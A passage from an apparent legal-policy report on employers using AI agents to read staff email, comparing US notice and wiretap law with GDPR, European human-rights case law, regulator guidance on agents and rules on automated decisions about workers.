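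Maine's law goes furthest. It bars employers from using audio or video monitoring in a worker's home or car unless the job requires it, and it lets workers refuse to install tracking software on their own phones without being punished. It took effect as law on 11 January 2026 without the governor's signature, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). For messages on work accounts, though, Maine requires only notice. Gelman and colleagues describe the law as also requiring employers to specify the type and purpose of monitoring, but neither the legislature's summary nor the labor department's includes that requirement.

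None of the four laws requires a firm to disclose who may question an agent, what it may infer, how long it retains information or whether managers will use its answers. Nor do they let staff refuse monitoring of their work accounts. An agent may not always trigger the duty to give notice. New York and Delaware exempt processes that target no particular individual and only maintain or protect the computer system. An agent's index targets nobody in particular, but it exists to answer questions, so it should fall outside the exemption. A firm could still argue that building an index isn't monitoring anyone.

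The fines are a weak deterrent. New York's maximum for a first offence is less than the cost of having a model read 19 employees' messages for a year, at the $27 each estimated earlier. Delaware's fine per violation is smaller, but a firm that failed to notify 1,000 people would owe $100,000 if a court counted each person as a separate violation. Employees cannot sue under Maine's law themselves, according to Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance*.

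Even a vague notice is useful. An employee who knows that the firm may read her email can phone a colleague instead, and a firm that has to mention this at every job interview may think harder about whether it needs the tool.

### Whether staying means agreeing

Ana kept using the firm's email after she signed the notice. The employer can fairly argue that she consented to monitoring of her news to Ben, since she could have told him from her own phone. But she cannot do her job without email, so her continued use shows only that she wanted to keep the job. She also could not stop the agent from drawing conclusions from work messages, such as her request to move a meeting because of a scan.

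Knowing about a practice is also different from agreeing to it. A tenant may know that his landlord has a spare key without agreeing that the landlord may come in and read his post. The employer's defenders can reply that people accept low pay and long hours under the same pressure, and courts still enforce those contracts. That is their best reply, and it would justify a good deal of monitoring if workers knew the terms. Ana knew what salary she was accepting and could compare it with other offers, but in 2023 neither she nor the firm could have described the staffing agent.

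American courts have mostly avoided this question by asking whether the employee had a reasonable expectation of privacy. In Bourke v. Nissan (1993), a trainer demonstrating the email system at a car dealership happened to open a personal, sexual message by Bonita Bourke. Nissan then read more of her mail and disciplined her and a colleague. A California appeals court held that the two women could not reasonably expect privacy because they had signed a form restricting the computers to company business and had known for months that other people sometimes read email. The form limited only how employees used the computers and did not mention monitoring, but the court still treated it as evidence against their privacy claim. The court did not publish the decision as a precedent.

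Pillsbury, a food company, repeatedly assured its staff that their email was confidential and that it would not use it to discipline them. It nevertheless fired Michael Smyth, a regional manager, after he replied to his supervisor from home with threats to "kill the backstabbing bastards", as Employer-Employee Law's *Section 31 Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2008) recounts. In Smyth v. Pillsbury (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed his suit, holding that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages he voluntarily sent his supervisor over the company system, despite the company's assurances. The court added that even if he had, the company's interest in preventing unprofessional or illegal messages would have outweighed his privacy.

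Smyth lost even though he had received no warning and had not consented. If employees have no privacy in company email even when they have been promised confidentiality, an employer hardly needs to notify them that it may read their messages. Smyth's facts were unusually weak because he had written to his boss, who was free to show the message to anyone. Ana's email to Ben is a harder case. But courts in many states have followed Smyth, and the usual American rule is that employees have no privacy interest in company email.

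The exceptions depend on the account and the wording of the policy. *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, by Adem, Mitchell and Pontious, describes Stengart v. Loving Care (2010), in which an employee had used a company laptop to email her lawyer from a personal account. New Jersey's highest court sided with her because it would not infer consent from an ambiguous policy. It did not treat the company's ownership of the laptop as decisive, and it noted the unequal bargaining power between the two sides. An agent that can read whatever Ana opens on her laptop could easily produce a similar case.

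Public employees are also protected by the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government. In City of Ontario v. Quon (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's review of text messages on an officer's pager because the review had a legitimate work purpose and was not excessively intrusive. The justices declined to decide how much privacy employees can expect when using an employer's equipment. Their reasoning gives less support to asking an AI agent an open-ended question about who seems unhappy, because that search has no defined purpose to limit its scope.

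### When reading a message counts as intercepting it

Consent matters more legally under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), because people can sue under that law. According to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, damages can reach $10,000 per violation or $100 a day, whichever is greater. If Ana's 1,000 colleagues each won $10,000, the firm would owe $10 million.

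Title I of the Act bans the interception of calls and electronic messages. It has three exceptions that matter to employers:

- **Consent.** One party to the communication can consent for everyone, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a civil wrong.
- **Business use.** A firm may listen in on its own telephone equipment in the ordinary course of business.
- **Provider.** A company that provides a communication service may intercept messages in the ordinary course of providing it.

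Title II covers stored messages and is much less strict. It bans unauthorised access, but the service provider can authorise access, and an employer that runs its own mail system is the provider. An employer that rents mailboxes from Microsoft has a slightly less clear claim to the same exception, though its administrators control the accounts.

An agent that answers questions from an index reads stored messages, so Title I probably doesn't apply to it and the firm needs nobody's consent under federal law. Title I may apply to an agent that acts on each message as it arrives. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the wiretapping conviction of a tax-agency employee who had secretly set his supervisor's email program to forward him copies of incoming mail. By that reasoning, an agent that alerts Ana's manager whenever a recruiter writes to her may be intercepting her mail, and the firm would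 need one of Title I's exceptions.

California's wiretap law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, similarly distinguishes between reading messages in transit and retrieving them from storage. Nissan won partly because it had retrieved Bourke's messages from storage. Claims still fail when plaintiffs don't allege an interception in transit, as happened in an early ruling against a woman who sued over tracking on a hotel website, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Amended Complaint in Hotel Website Wiretapping Suit* (2026).

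This distinction made sense when intercepting meant tapping a wire, but it has little to do with what Ana stands to lose. Her manager learns the same thing whether the agent reads the recruiter's email a second or a week after it arrives. A careful employer could get most of the benefit of live monitoring by having the agent search stored mail every morning.

### How far consent to monitoring extends

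A 1983 case closely resembles Ana's. Carmie Watkins sold advertising by telephone for L.M. Berry, which had told its staff that it monitored sales calls and would listen to personal calls only long enough to recognise them as personal. When a friend called her at work, a supervisor listened to them discuss Watkins's recent job interview with another company. In Watkins v. L.M. Berry, a federal appeals court held that she had consented only to the policy as the firm had described it. Knowing that the firm could listen to every call was not the same as consenting to it. The business-use exception also stopped applying once the supervisor knew the call was personal.

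Watkins could rely on a narrow policy. Employers now draft broad policies to prevent this, and the wording New York requires is as broad as possible. Because Ana signed a notice in those words, a court would probably find that she had consented to an agent reading her email. It is less clear whether she consented to whatever conclusions the agent might draw from it.

The employer's best argument is that all monitoring involves drawing conclusions. A supervisor who is allowed to listen to a sales call can also conclude that the seller sounds tired, and permission to read would be pointless if the reader could not think about the text. This argument holds for conclusions that a writer could foresee. Someone who complains about pay in a monitored channel can expect a report that she is unhappy about it. The argument doesn't hold for conclusions like those in research by Srivastava and colleagues,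 which linked the style of people's email to their later dismissal. Ana can leave the recruiter out of her work email, but she cannot withhold a pattern in her pronouns that she doesn't know about, and it is hard to see how she could have agreed to reveal it. Adem and colleagues argue that inferential surveillance differs from older monitoring in kind, not just in degree.

Consent to having messages read also doesn't cover storing what an agent learns or infers from them. The notice warns Ana that the firm may monitor her at any time, which suggests monitoring on separate occasions. But Copilot's saved memories outlast the conversations they came from, and an agent's guess that she will resign may stay in her manager's chat history long after she has decided to remain. A fair notice would give a date by which such conclusions expire, but none of the four state laws requires one.

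Even if Ana had understood and accepted everything the agent does, her consent to having her messages read would not make every use of what it finds legitimate. Her employer could not legally refuse her a promotion because she is pregnant, whatever she signed.

### Whether the AI vendor is an eavesdropper

An agent usually belongs to a vendor, which may be liable for eavesdropping if it counts as an outsider to the conversation. Recent suits on this point mostly concern phone calls and meetings, which software must capture live.

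The ruling most favourable to vendors is *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Heartland provides administrative services to dental clinics and had moved their phones to a RingCentral system whose AI transcribes calls, summarises them and analyses callers' tone. Megan Lisota, a patient, said nobody had told her about this. The judge allowed her to bring the case because software listening in on a call resembles the traditional wrong of intruding on someone's private affairs. That reasoning conflicts with Posner's claim that a machine cannot invade privacy.

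Lisota lost on the provider exception. She argued that connecting a call doesn't require AI analysis. The judge replied that RingCentral sells more than connections, since it advertises an "AI-powered business communications platform", which cannot work without listening to calls. In the judge's view, even training RingCentral's models on the calls was incidental to providing the service. The judge contrasted this with earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had allegedly scanned private messages to target advertising. Lisota amended her suit and argued that this reasoning had no limit. The judge dismissed the suit for good on 24 July, finding that the facts "fall well within" the limit that exists, according to Busch in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*.

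Lisota's objection has some force, because if a vendor's ordinary business is whatever it advertises, the vendor can widen the exception by advertising more. Microsoft and Slack both sell search and summaries of workplace messages, so that reading would protect their agents quite well.

Courts in California have been harder on vendors. State law exempts the parties to a conversation, and judges disagree about when a vendor shares its customer's exemption. The "extension" test treats a vendor that merely works for its customer as the customer's tool, like a tape recorder, while the "capability" test treats a vendor that could use the conversation for its own purposes as a third party. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a case in which a judge chose the capability test for software that took orders for Domino's.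 Holland & Knight (2026) describes another ruling that applied it to Invoca, whose software spots phrases and detects sentiment in calls.

The case closest to office life concerns Otter, an AI note-taker that joins online meetings. Justin Brewer, the lead plaintiff, never had an account, but someone else's Otter recorded him. Otter argued that it acts only for the host. On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main federal and California wiretapping claims proceed (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them to develop its own models, which could make it an eavesdropper.

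One federal judge treated model training as part of the service, and another treated it as a sign of eavesdropping. They were applying partly different laws, and the judge in the Otter case decided only that the claims deserve a hearing. If the Californian approach spreads, an employer's risk will depend on whether its contract stops the vendor from reusing messages. Slack's claim that its model retains nothing would then help considerably in court, but it would not help Ana, whose problem is what the vendor sends back to her manager.

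### People who never saw the notice

If Ben's sister, who has never worked for the firm, writes to his work address about her divorce, the agent can read that email too. None of the four notice laws covers her, because they protect only employees.

Federal law treats Ben's consent as enough for both of them, so Ana's signature hardly matters for her own email to Ben, because his would be enough. California requires the consent of everyone in the conversation, and its law allows at least $5,000 per violation without proof of harm, according to the National Law Review. Gelman and colleagues note that every state has some rule of one-party or all-party consent, so the sister's rights depend partly on where she lives.

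All-party consent works for phone calls because a recorded voice can announce the monitoring and the caller can hang up. Email doesn't allow this, since an automatic reply from the firm would reach Ben's sister only after her message had arrived. Some newer call tools also make no announcement. Baird Holm describes a suit against Granola, a note-taking tool that captures sound from one user's computer and never appears in the list of participants. Otter's terms make the account holder who invites the software responsible for getting the necessary permissions.

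The sister would still face obstacles in California. If the agent read her message from storage, the firm could use the argument that worked for Nissan. It might also claim to be a party to any message sent to its own address. That claim is reasonable for a complaint that a customer sends to the firm, but not for family news. She would also have to show that the message was private. O'Connell reports that in the Otter case, the invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, and that calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough.

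A firm that wanted to respect outsiders' privacy could tell its agent to ignore mail from personal addresses. This would be crude, since some customers use personal addresses, but it would be easy to apply and would not depend on how courts settle the wiretapping question. That could take years, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*.

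### Why European law distrusts an employee's consent

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, consent is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. European regulators consider that employees can rarely refuse freely, because the employer controls their pay and jobs. A notice like Ana's would therefore not establish consent. If the firm relied on her consent anyway, she could withdraw it at any time, and the staffing agent would have to stop reading her mail.

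Consent can still work for something truly optional. A European firm could invite staff to share their messages, as many office workers told Qualtrics they would, provided that those who declined suffered no disadvantage. This would be difficult in a team of ten, where the manager would soon know who had declined.

European employers must still tell staff about monitoring, but notice alone does not authorize it. Employers usually rely on a legal ground other than consent, most often legitimate interest, and must justify the monitoring whether or not staff agreed to it.

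## Necessity, purpose and proportionality in European law

European employers can rarely rely on consent to justify monitoring their staff. They must instead have a proper purpose, need the monitoring to achieve it, and intrude no more than that purpose warrants. These requirements come from the GDPR and the European Convention on Human Rights. The GDPR applies directly to employers in the European Union, and Britain kept its own version when it left. The Convention binds 46 governments, whose courts must protect private life and correspondence even from intrusion by private firms.

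If Ana's firm were in Dublin, it could not defend its staffing agent with Posner's argument that a computer cannot invade privacy. The GDPR covers any processing of information about an identifiable person, and storing or searching an email counts as processing even if no person reads it.

### Legitimate interests and purposes

An employer that relies on legitimate interest has to show three things:

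1. It has a real and lawful interest. The EU's Court of Justice accepts commercial interests.
2. It needs the data for that interest, because no less intrusive method would work reasonably well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own, taking into account what those people could reasonably expect.

Planning cover for the spring easily meets the first requirement. Most disputes concern the other two.

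The employer must also state specific purposes in advance. The GDPR lists what to consider when deciding whether purpose limitation allows a new use: the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which the employer collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards. The firm stores Ana's email to Ben in order to run a mail service. Using it to forecast who will be away has little connection with that purpose, involves information about her health, and could keep her from being promoted. The GDPR's factors are close to those in Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, but they are enforceable by fines.

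Under the principle of data minimisation, employers may process only the data they need for their purpose. This is hard to reconcile with a general-purpose agent, which is useful because nobody has to decide beforehand what data it will need. A purpose such as "helping staff work more productively" would cover almost any question a manager could type, so a regulator could not use it to judge what data is necessary.

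### Pregnancy, unions and guesses

An employer needs more than a legitimate interest to process special categories of information, which include health, trade union membership, political opinions, religious belief and sexual orientation. The processing must also fall under a listed exception, such as explicit consent, a duty under employment law or the defence of a legal claim. The employment law exception covers paying Ana during maternity leave, but it almost certainly does not cover working out that she is pregnant before she has told anyone at the firm except Ben.

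The Court of Justice has held that personal data can be specially protected because of what can be inferred from it. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian rule that required officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to be published online. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the court treated it as specially protected. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else. It would therefore be hard to argue that an agent's opinion that Ana is probably pregnant is unprotected because it is only a guess.

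A 2023 ruling against Meta went further. The court said the ban applies whether or not the sensitive conclusion is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. It also said that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items, one such item brings the whole collection under the ban. Taken literally, that would outlaw most company mail servers, since some of thirty million messages are bound to mention somebody's illness, but regulators do not treat ordinary email that way. One way to reconcile the two is to ask what the processing reveals and to whom. A mail server reveals Ana's news only to Ben, while an agent that answers her manager reveals it to the manager.

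### Impact assessments and national rules

Before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, an employer must write a data protection impact assessment. In it, the employer describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator before starting. An agent that reads every employee's mail would very probably need an assessment, because it combines new technology, sensitive information and people who depend on the employer for their living.

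Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries add more specific rules for employment, through legislation or collective agreements, as long as the rules protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights. Two Court of Justice rulings limit how far such rules can depart from the general law. In 2023, in a dispute over live-streamed lessons in the German state of Hesse, the court held that a national rule that merely repeats the GDPR's conditions does not count as more specific. National courts must set such a rule aside and apply the GDPR directly.

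In the 2024 case, a German company tested a cloud personnel system with real employee data and transferred more data than its agreement with the works council allowed. The court held that such agreements must themselves satisfy the GDPR's requirements, including necessity, and that judges may review them fully. A German court later awarded €200 to the employee who sued. Ana's firm therefore couldn't make its staffing agent lawful just by getting staff representatives to sign an agreement.

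### Copland and Bărbulescu

Lynette Copland was personal assistant to the principal of a Welsh college, whose management tracked her phone calls, email and internet use without telling her. In Copland v. United Kingdom (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that email sent from work is protected in the same way as phone calls. It also held that collecting and storing details of her calls, such as their dates, their lengths and the numbers, interfered with her rights even if the college never used them against her. This comes close to the control account of privacy. Copland won because no British law at the time regulated such monitoring.

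The leading case on monitoring the content of messages is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' enquiries. The company banned personal use of its equipment. For nine days in July 2007 it recorded his messages as he sent them. When he said he had used the account only for work, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and then dismissed him. He had signed a notice reminding staff of the ban, but possibly only after the recording had begun.

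Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and in 2016 a panel of seven judges in Strasbourg found no violation. The Grand Chamber of 17 judges disagreed. It left open how much privacy he could expect under such strict rules, but held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". An American court had reached nearly the opposite result in Smyth v. Pillsbury. The judges in Strasbourg listed what national courts should ask:

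- Did the employer tell staff beforehand that it might monitor their messages, and make clear what kind of monitoring it would do?
- Did it look only at who wrote to whom, or at what they wrote? How many of the messages did it cover, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
- What reasons did it have? Reading the content requires weightier ones.
- Could it have achieved its aim without reading the full content?
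- What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results only for the aim it had declared?
- What safeguards did the employee have? In particular, could the employer open messages without having warned staff that it might?

The employee must also be able to take these questions to a court. A notice like the one Ana signed in New York would do badly on the question about notice because it does not describe what the firm will do.

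The court's explanatory note, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), stresses that employers may still monitor messages and dismiss people for personal internet use. Bărbulescu had claimed about €60,000 in lost wages and €200,000 for other harm, but ten years after his dismissal he received only €1,365 for costs. The case matters mainly because it tells judges in 46 countries how to assess similar cases.

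### Two agents put through the tests

The table applies these tests to the staffing agent and to an assistant such as Copilot or Slackbot.

| Test | Staffing agent with organisation-wide access | Assistant with delegated access |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Legitimate, but managers can ask about anything | Clear when users ask about their own work |
| Necessity | Likely to fail, since approved leave and project dates would do most of the job | Likely to pass for summaries of the user's own messages |
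| Balance | Likely to fail, since it uses private messages in ways their writers don't expect | Usually passes, unless permissions are wrong |
| Special categories | Fails when an answer reveals or guesses at a pregnancy | Fails if a manager asks about health or union activity |
| Extent | All content, all staff, no end date | Only what the user can open |

The staffing agent's weakest point is necessity. A firm of 1,000 can plan for parental leave without knowing who will take it. If about 20 people have taken it in each of the past five years, the firm can budget for 20 again. The firm can fairly reply that hiring a good engineer takes months, so leave applications arrive too late. Planning from totals doesn't help a manager with only ten engineers, who may have to wait until Ana tells him. National laws give pregnant employees some choice over when to tell their employer, and an agent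 that finds out first takes that choice away.

Organisation-wide access is not always unlawful. An agent that searches shared customer mailboxes for unanswered complaints has a narrow purpose and reads mail that was never private. After a harassment complaint, an investigator might use an agent to search two people's messages over three months. The firm would have a specific reason, a limited scope and an end date, and reading the messages might be the only way to find out what happened.

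A delegated assistant is much easier to justify, but the firm has to justify both installing it and how people use it. If Ana asks for a summary of the messages she missed on holiday, her colleagues could expect her to read them anyway. If her manager asks what the engineers are unhappy about, the firm can argue that he is doing his job, though it should have told staff that he might ask. If he asks which of them seems pregnant, he is asking for health data, and no exception fits, even though he could open every message used in the answer. Even if Ana had announced her pregnancy in the company-wide channel, the GDPR's exception for information a person has "manifestly made public" probably wouldn't apply, because only co-workers could read it.

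Delegated assistants also create new records. If the manager uses Copilot, the hidden folder in his mailbox will hold a written guess about Ana that she has never seen. The impact assessment would have to cover who can read that folder and when the firm will delete the contents.

### When security requires broad monitoring

Employers may object that the law restricts monitoring but also gives them duties that are hard to meet without it. The GDPR requires them to keep personal data secure, and EU financial rules require investment firms to record conversations about clients' orders and keep the recordings for years. A firm that cannot see what its staff are doing cannot easily stop one of them from stealing the customer list.

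A good objection to a ban on monitoring everybody is that some broad monitoring is probably necessary. A filter that checks every message for malicious attachments is an example, because an attack can arrive in any mailbox. But the filter reports only attacks, so nobody learns from it that an employee is pregnant. The duty to record investment advice is also limited. It covers the people who give the advice, not the engineers, and purpose limitation bars the firm from searching the recordings for signs that an adviser plans to resign.

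The risk also has to be real. The Romanian courts had mentioned possible damage to the firm's computers and leaks of trade secrets, but the Strasbourg court called these reasons theoretical because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed his employer to either risk. In López Ribalda, a 2019 Spanish case, the same court accepted ten days of hidden camera recording at a supermarket that had lost about €80,000 of stock in five months, where the manager had reason to suspect his cashiers. A well-founded suspicion can therefore excuse an employer's failure to warn employees that they are being monitored.

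Gelman and colleagues, who write from a security perspective, also recommend collecting only what the observed risk requires. Some checks need no message content. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a free program that looks for unapproved AI agents on Windows computers, such as one an employee has installed without telling the IT department. Once an hour, it checks which programs are connected to AI services, what is installed and how it is configured. It never reads content or blocks anything, and it shows the user a notice about the check to acknowledge.

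They tested the program five times on one computer with 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary programs. It found every agent in most runs and never mistook the look-alike programs they built for agents, whereas two simpler rules based on behaviour flagged all the look-alikes. It detected an agent that ran only intermittently in about one scan in three. If scans were independent, eight in a working day would catch that agent about 96% of the time. The test is small, and the program would miss an assistant like Ben's if that assistant runs on its vendor's servers. The firm can find that one from its own list of permissions, again without reading anyone's mail.

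Targeted checks will miss some thieves whom a search of all messages would catch. Under the proportionality principle, a court can still decide that catching one more thief does not justify reading 1,000 people's correspondence.

### Fines

No fine in this table involved an AI agent, but several punished practices that an agent makes easier.

| Employer | Regulator and year | What it did | Fine |
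|---|---|---|---|
| H&M | Hamburg, 2020 | Kept notes on employees' health, holidays and family problems | €35.3 million |
| Amazon France Logistique | France, 2023 | Measured warehouse workers through their scanners | €32 million |
| Lazio region | Italy, 2022 | Checked email records of staff in its legal office | €100,000 |
| Selectra | Italy, 2024 | Backed up mailboxes and used a former sales agent's email in a lawsuit | €80,000 |
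| Lombardy region | Italy, 2025 | Kept email records for 90 days and browsing records for a year | €50,000 |
| A property company | France, 2024 | Filmed staff, took screenshots and timed their inactivity | €40,000 |

The H&M case most resembles what an agent could do. Managers at H&M's service centre in Nuremberg talked to people returning from holiday or sick leave and wrote down what they heard about illnesses and families. The firm used these notes, among other things, in decisions about those employees. The notes came to light in 2019, when a mistake made the network drive they were stored on visible across the company for a few hours. At Ana's firm, much of the same kind of information is already in the messages, so the agent can compile it when asked, without managers having to hold conversations or write notes.

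Amazon's case shows how a tool's purpose can change. Gelman and colleagues note that the company had not designed its scanners for surveillance, but used them to measure how fast each person scanned. One indicator flagged workers who scanned an item within 1.25 seconds of the last, and another recorded breaks in scanning of ten minutes or more. The French regulator, the CNIL, considered it excessive to keep all this data on every worker for 31 days. Its fine was €32 million, before any appeal.

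The Italian decisions concerned metadata, such as senders, recipients, times and message sizes, as well as content. In 2024 the Italian regulator advised employers to keep mail system logs for no more than about 21 days, unless they could justify a longer period or had followed the collective procedure that Italian law requires for monitoring tools. The advice does not cover messages in people's own mailboxes, so the limit does not directly apply to Copilot's index. It is odd that a firm might have to delete its log of Ana's email to Ben after about three weeks, while an agent can search the email itself for years.

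The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than any penalty in the American notice laws. But most European employers will never face a fine near the maximum, and Lombardy's €50,000 fine is about what Ana's firm spends on one employee in a year. A regulator can also order a firm to stop processing the data, which may matter more to an employer that has built its work around an agent.

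### Regulators on agents

The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report of its early views on AI agents in January 2026. The ICO warned that organisations might define their purposes too broadly or give agents "unfettered access" to data and systems, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026). NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks* quotes the ICO as saying that firms "must have a justifiable reason" for an agent to access and use information. An employer that let an agent read all mail in case it proved useful would struggle to meet that requirement. The report has limited force because the ICO presents it as neither guidance nor formal regulation, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO promises clearer expectations in a code of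 practice on AI and automated decisions.

Lawyers have turned the ICO's views into practical advice. Mondaq's *ICO Tech Futures Report* tells firms to give an agent only the access its task requires and to cover inferences about special category data in their impact assessments. A firm that followed this advice would probably have to redesign the staffing agent.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, goes into more detail in its 71-page guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The employer must design and document how data moves between the systems an agent uses, according to Iglesias in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*. The guide also warns that adding an agent to an existing process usually changes the processing enough to require a fresh review, as apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent =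 1 new data output* (2026) reports. That undermines any employer's argument that Copilot changes nothing because it respects people's existing permissions.

European regulators have said much the same about monitoring in general for years. In 2017 the group of national regulators that became the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) told employers to prefer prevention to detection, for example by blocking a forbidden website instead of recording who visits it. The CNIL regards constant monitoring of staff as excessive except in unusual circumstances, and it applied that view to office work when it fined the property company.

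France also lets employees mark messages as personal. The French government told the judges in the Bărbulescu case that its courts presume anything on an employer's equipment to be professional unless the employee has clearly labelled it as personal. The rule gives both sides certainty, but it depends on employees remembering to label their messages. No one would think to label Ana's request to move a meeting because of a scan, since it is a work message.

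The EDPB (2026) has also worked with the European Commission on joint guidelines, due in 2026, on how data protection law fits with the EU's AI Act. Employers need them because both laws apply when an agent helps to judge workers.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change that matters most for Ana concerns access requests, which people can use to obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. She could use one to find the guess about her pregnancy in her manager's hidden folder.

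*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study of the proposal, done for the European Trade Union Institute. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how four cases that workers or regulators had won might have gone under the new rules. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose much of this information. Under the proposal, a company could argue that a worker wants the data for some purpose other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute, which is what Ana would want it for.

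Employers reasonably complain that lawyers use access requests to search for evidence before a lawsuit, and that going through years of email to answer one can take weeks. But the GDPR already allows firms to refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive, and agents weaken the complaint. If a model can read a year of Ana's messages for $27, a firm can hardly say that it is too expensive to find what it holds about her, although somebody would still have to check the results for other people's confidential information.

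The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could identify a person from it. That could have made it easier for a vendor to reuse staff messages after replacing names with codes. EU governments rejected the change. The negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) keeps the existing definition and adds standards for data with coded names, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

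Governments have moved closer to the Commission's position on training AI. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a protest by ETUCE, the European teachers' union federation, reports that a leaked draft would have named legitimate interest as a ground for using personal data to develop AI. White reports that the agreed text clarifies the lawful ground for such processing and includes safeguards. A rule like this would help a company that wants to train a model on its staff's messages, much as Meta trained one on keystrokes in America, but not a manager who wants to know which employees are pregnant.

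None of this is law yet. Negotiations between the institutions can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and its members are a long way from one. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled to the parts on data protection and electronic privacy. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, wants the reform to go further. Its *Digital Omnibus* reported in December 2026 that a split inside the largest group, the centre-right EPP, had paused the Parliament's talks. For now, Ana can still ask her firm for everything its agents have written about her, and it must normally answer within a month.

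## When an agent's summary becomes a decision about a worker

Suppose Ana's manager asks an agent to draft her annual appraisal from a year of messages. The agent writes a page and proposes a rating of 3 out of 5. He signs it unchanged, and the personnel department gives her the 2% raise that goes with a 3. If Ana complains, the manager can say he only accepted a draft, the department can say it applied a pay table, and the vendor can say it sells a writing tool. In Europe, her rights depend partly on who or what chose the rating.

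Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An appraisal that sets a worker's pay or prevents a promotion very probably has such an effect, while one that nobody acts on probably does not. It is harder to say whether a decision was solely automated when a person signed it.

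### Scores that somebody else relies on

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a debt. After a lender refused somebody a loan, SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, arguing that the lender had made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also noted that a narrower definition of a decision would leave applicants unable to get an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have to tell them.

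Ana's personnel department treats her rating of 3 much as lenders treated the score. If the department uses a table to look up the raise for each rating, nothing that happens after the rating can change her pay. The rating is then the decision, and the important question is how her manager arrived at it.

According to guidance from European regulators, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on Uber's decisions to cut off drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was hardly more than symbolic.

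By that standard, a manager who signs the agent's draft unchanged may still have made the decision himself. He made it if he compared the draft with his own notes, checked the claims he doubted and found nothing to correct, but if he signed ten appraisals in ten minutes, the agent made it. The signed page looks the same in both cases, so a firm that wants to rely on his judgment needs some record of it.

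If the agent did decide, the firm must show that automation was necessary for its contract with Ana, that a law authorised it, or that she explicitly consented. Consent is weak for the reasons that apply to all employees, and necessity is hard to argue when managers wrote appraisals for decades without agents. The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would help employers by letting them rely on the contract even where a person could have taken the decision. Ana could still give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. She could also ask how the agent reached the result. In 2025, after an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that a bare formula is not enough. Ana's firm could give her the instructions, the criteria and the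 messages the agent retrieved, but nobody could say exactly why a language model produced a 3.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies once a person really takes the decision, but the EU's AI Act still can. It lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including systems intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. An agent built to draft appraisals belongs on that list, however carefully managers read the drafts.

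The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that do profiling, which means automated processing that evaluates things such as a person's performance at work. A firm therefore can't rely on the exemption for an agent that drafts appraisals, even if it argues that drafting is preparatory.

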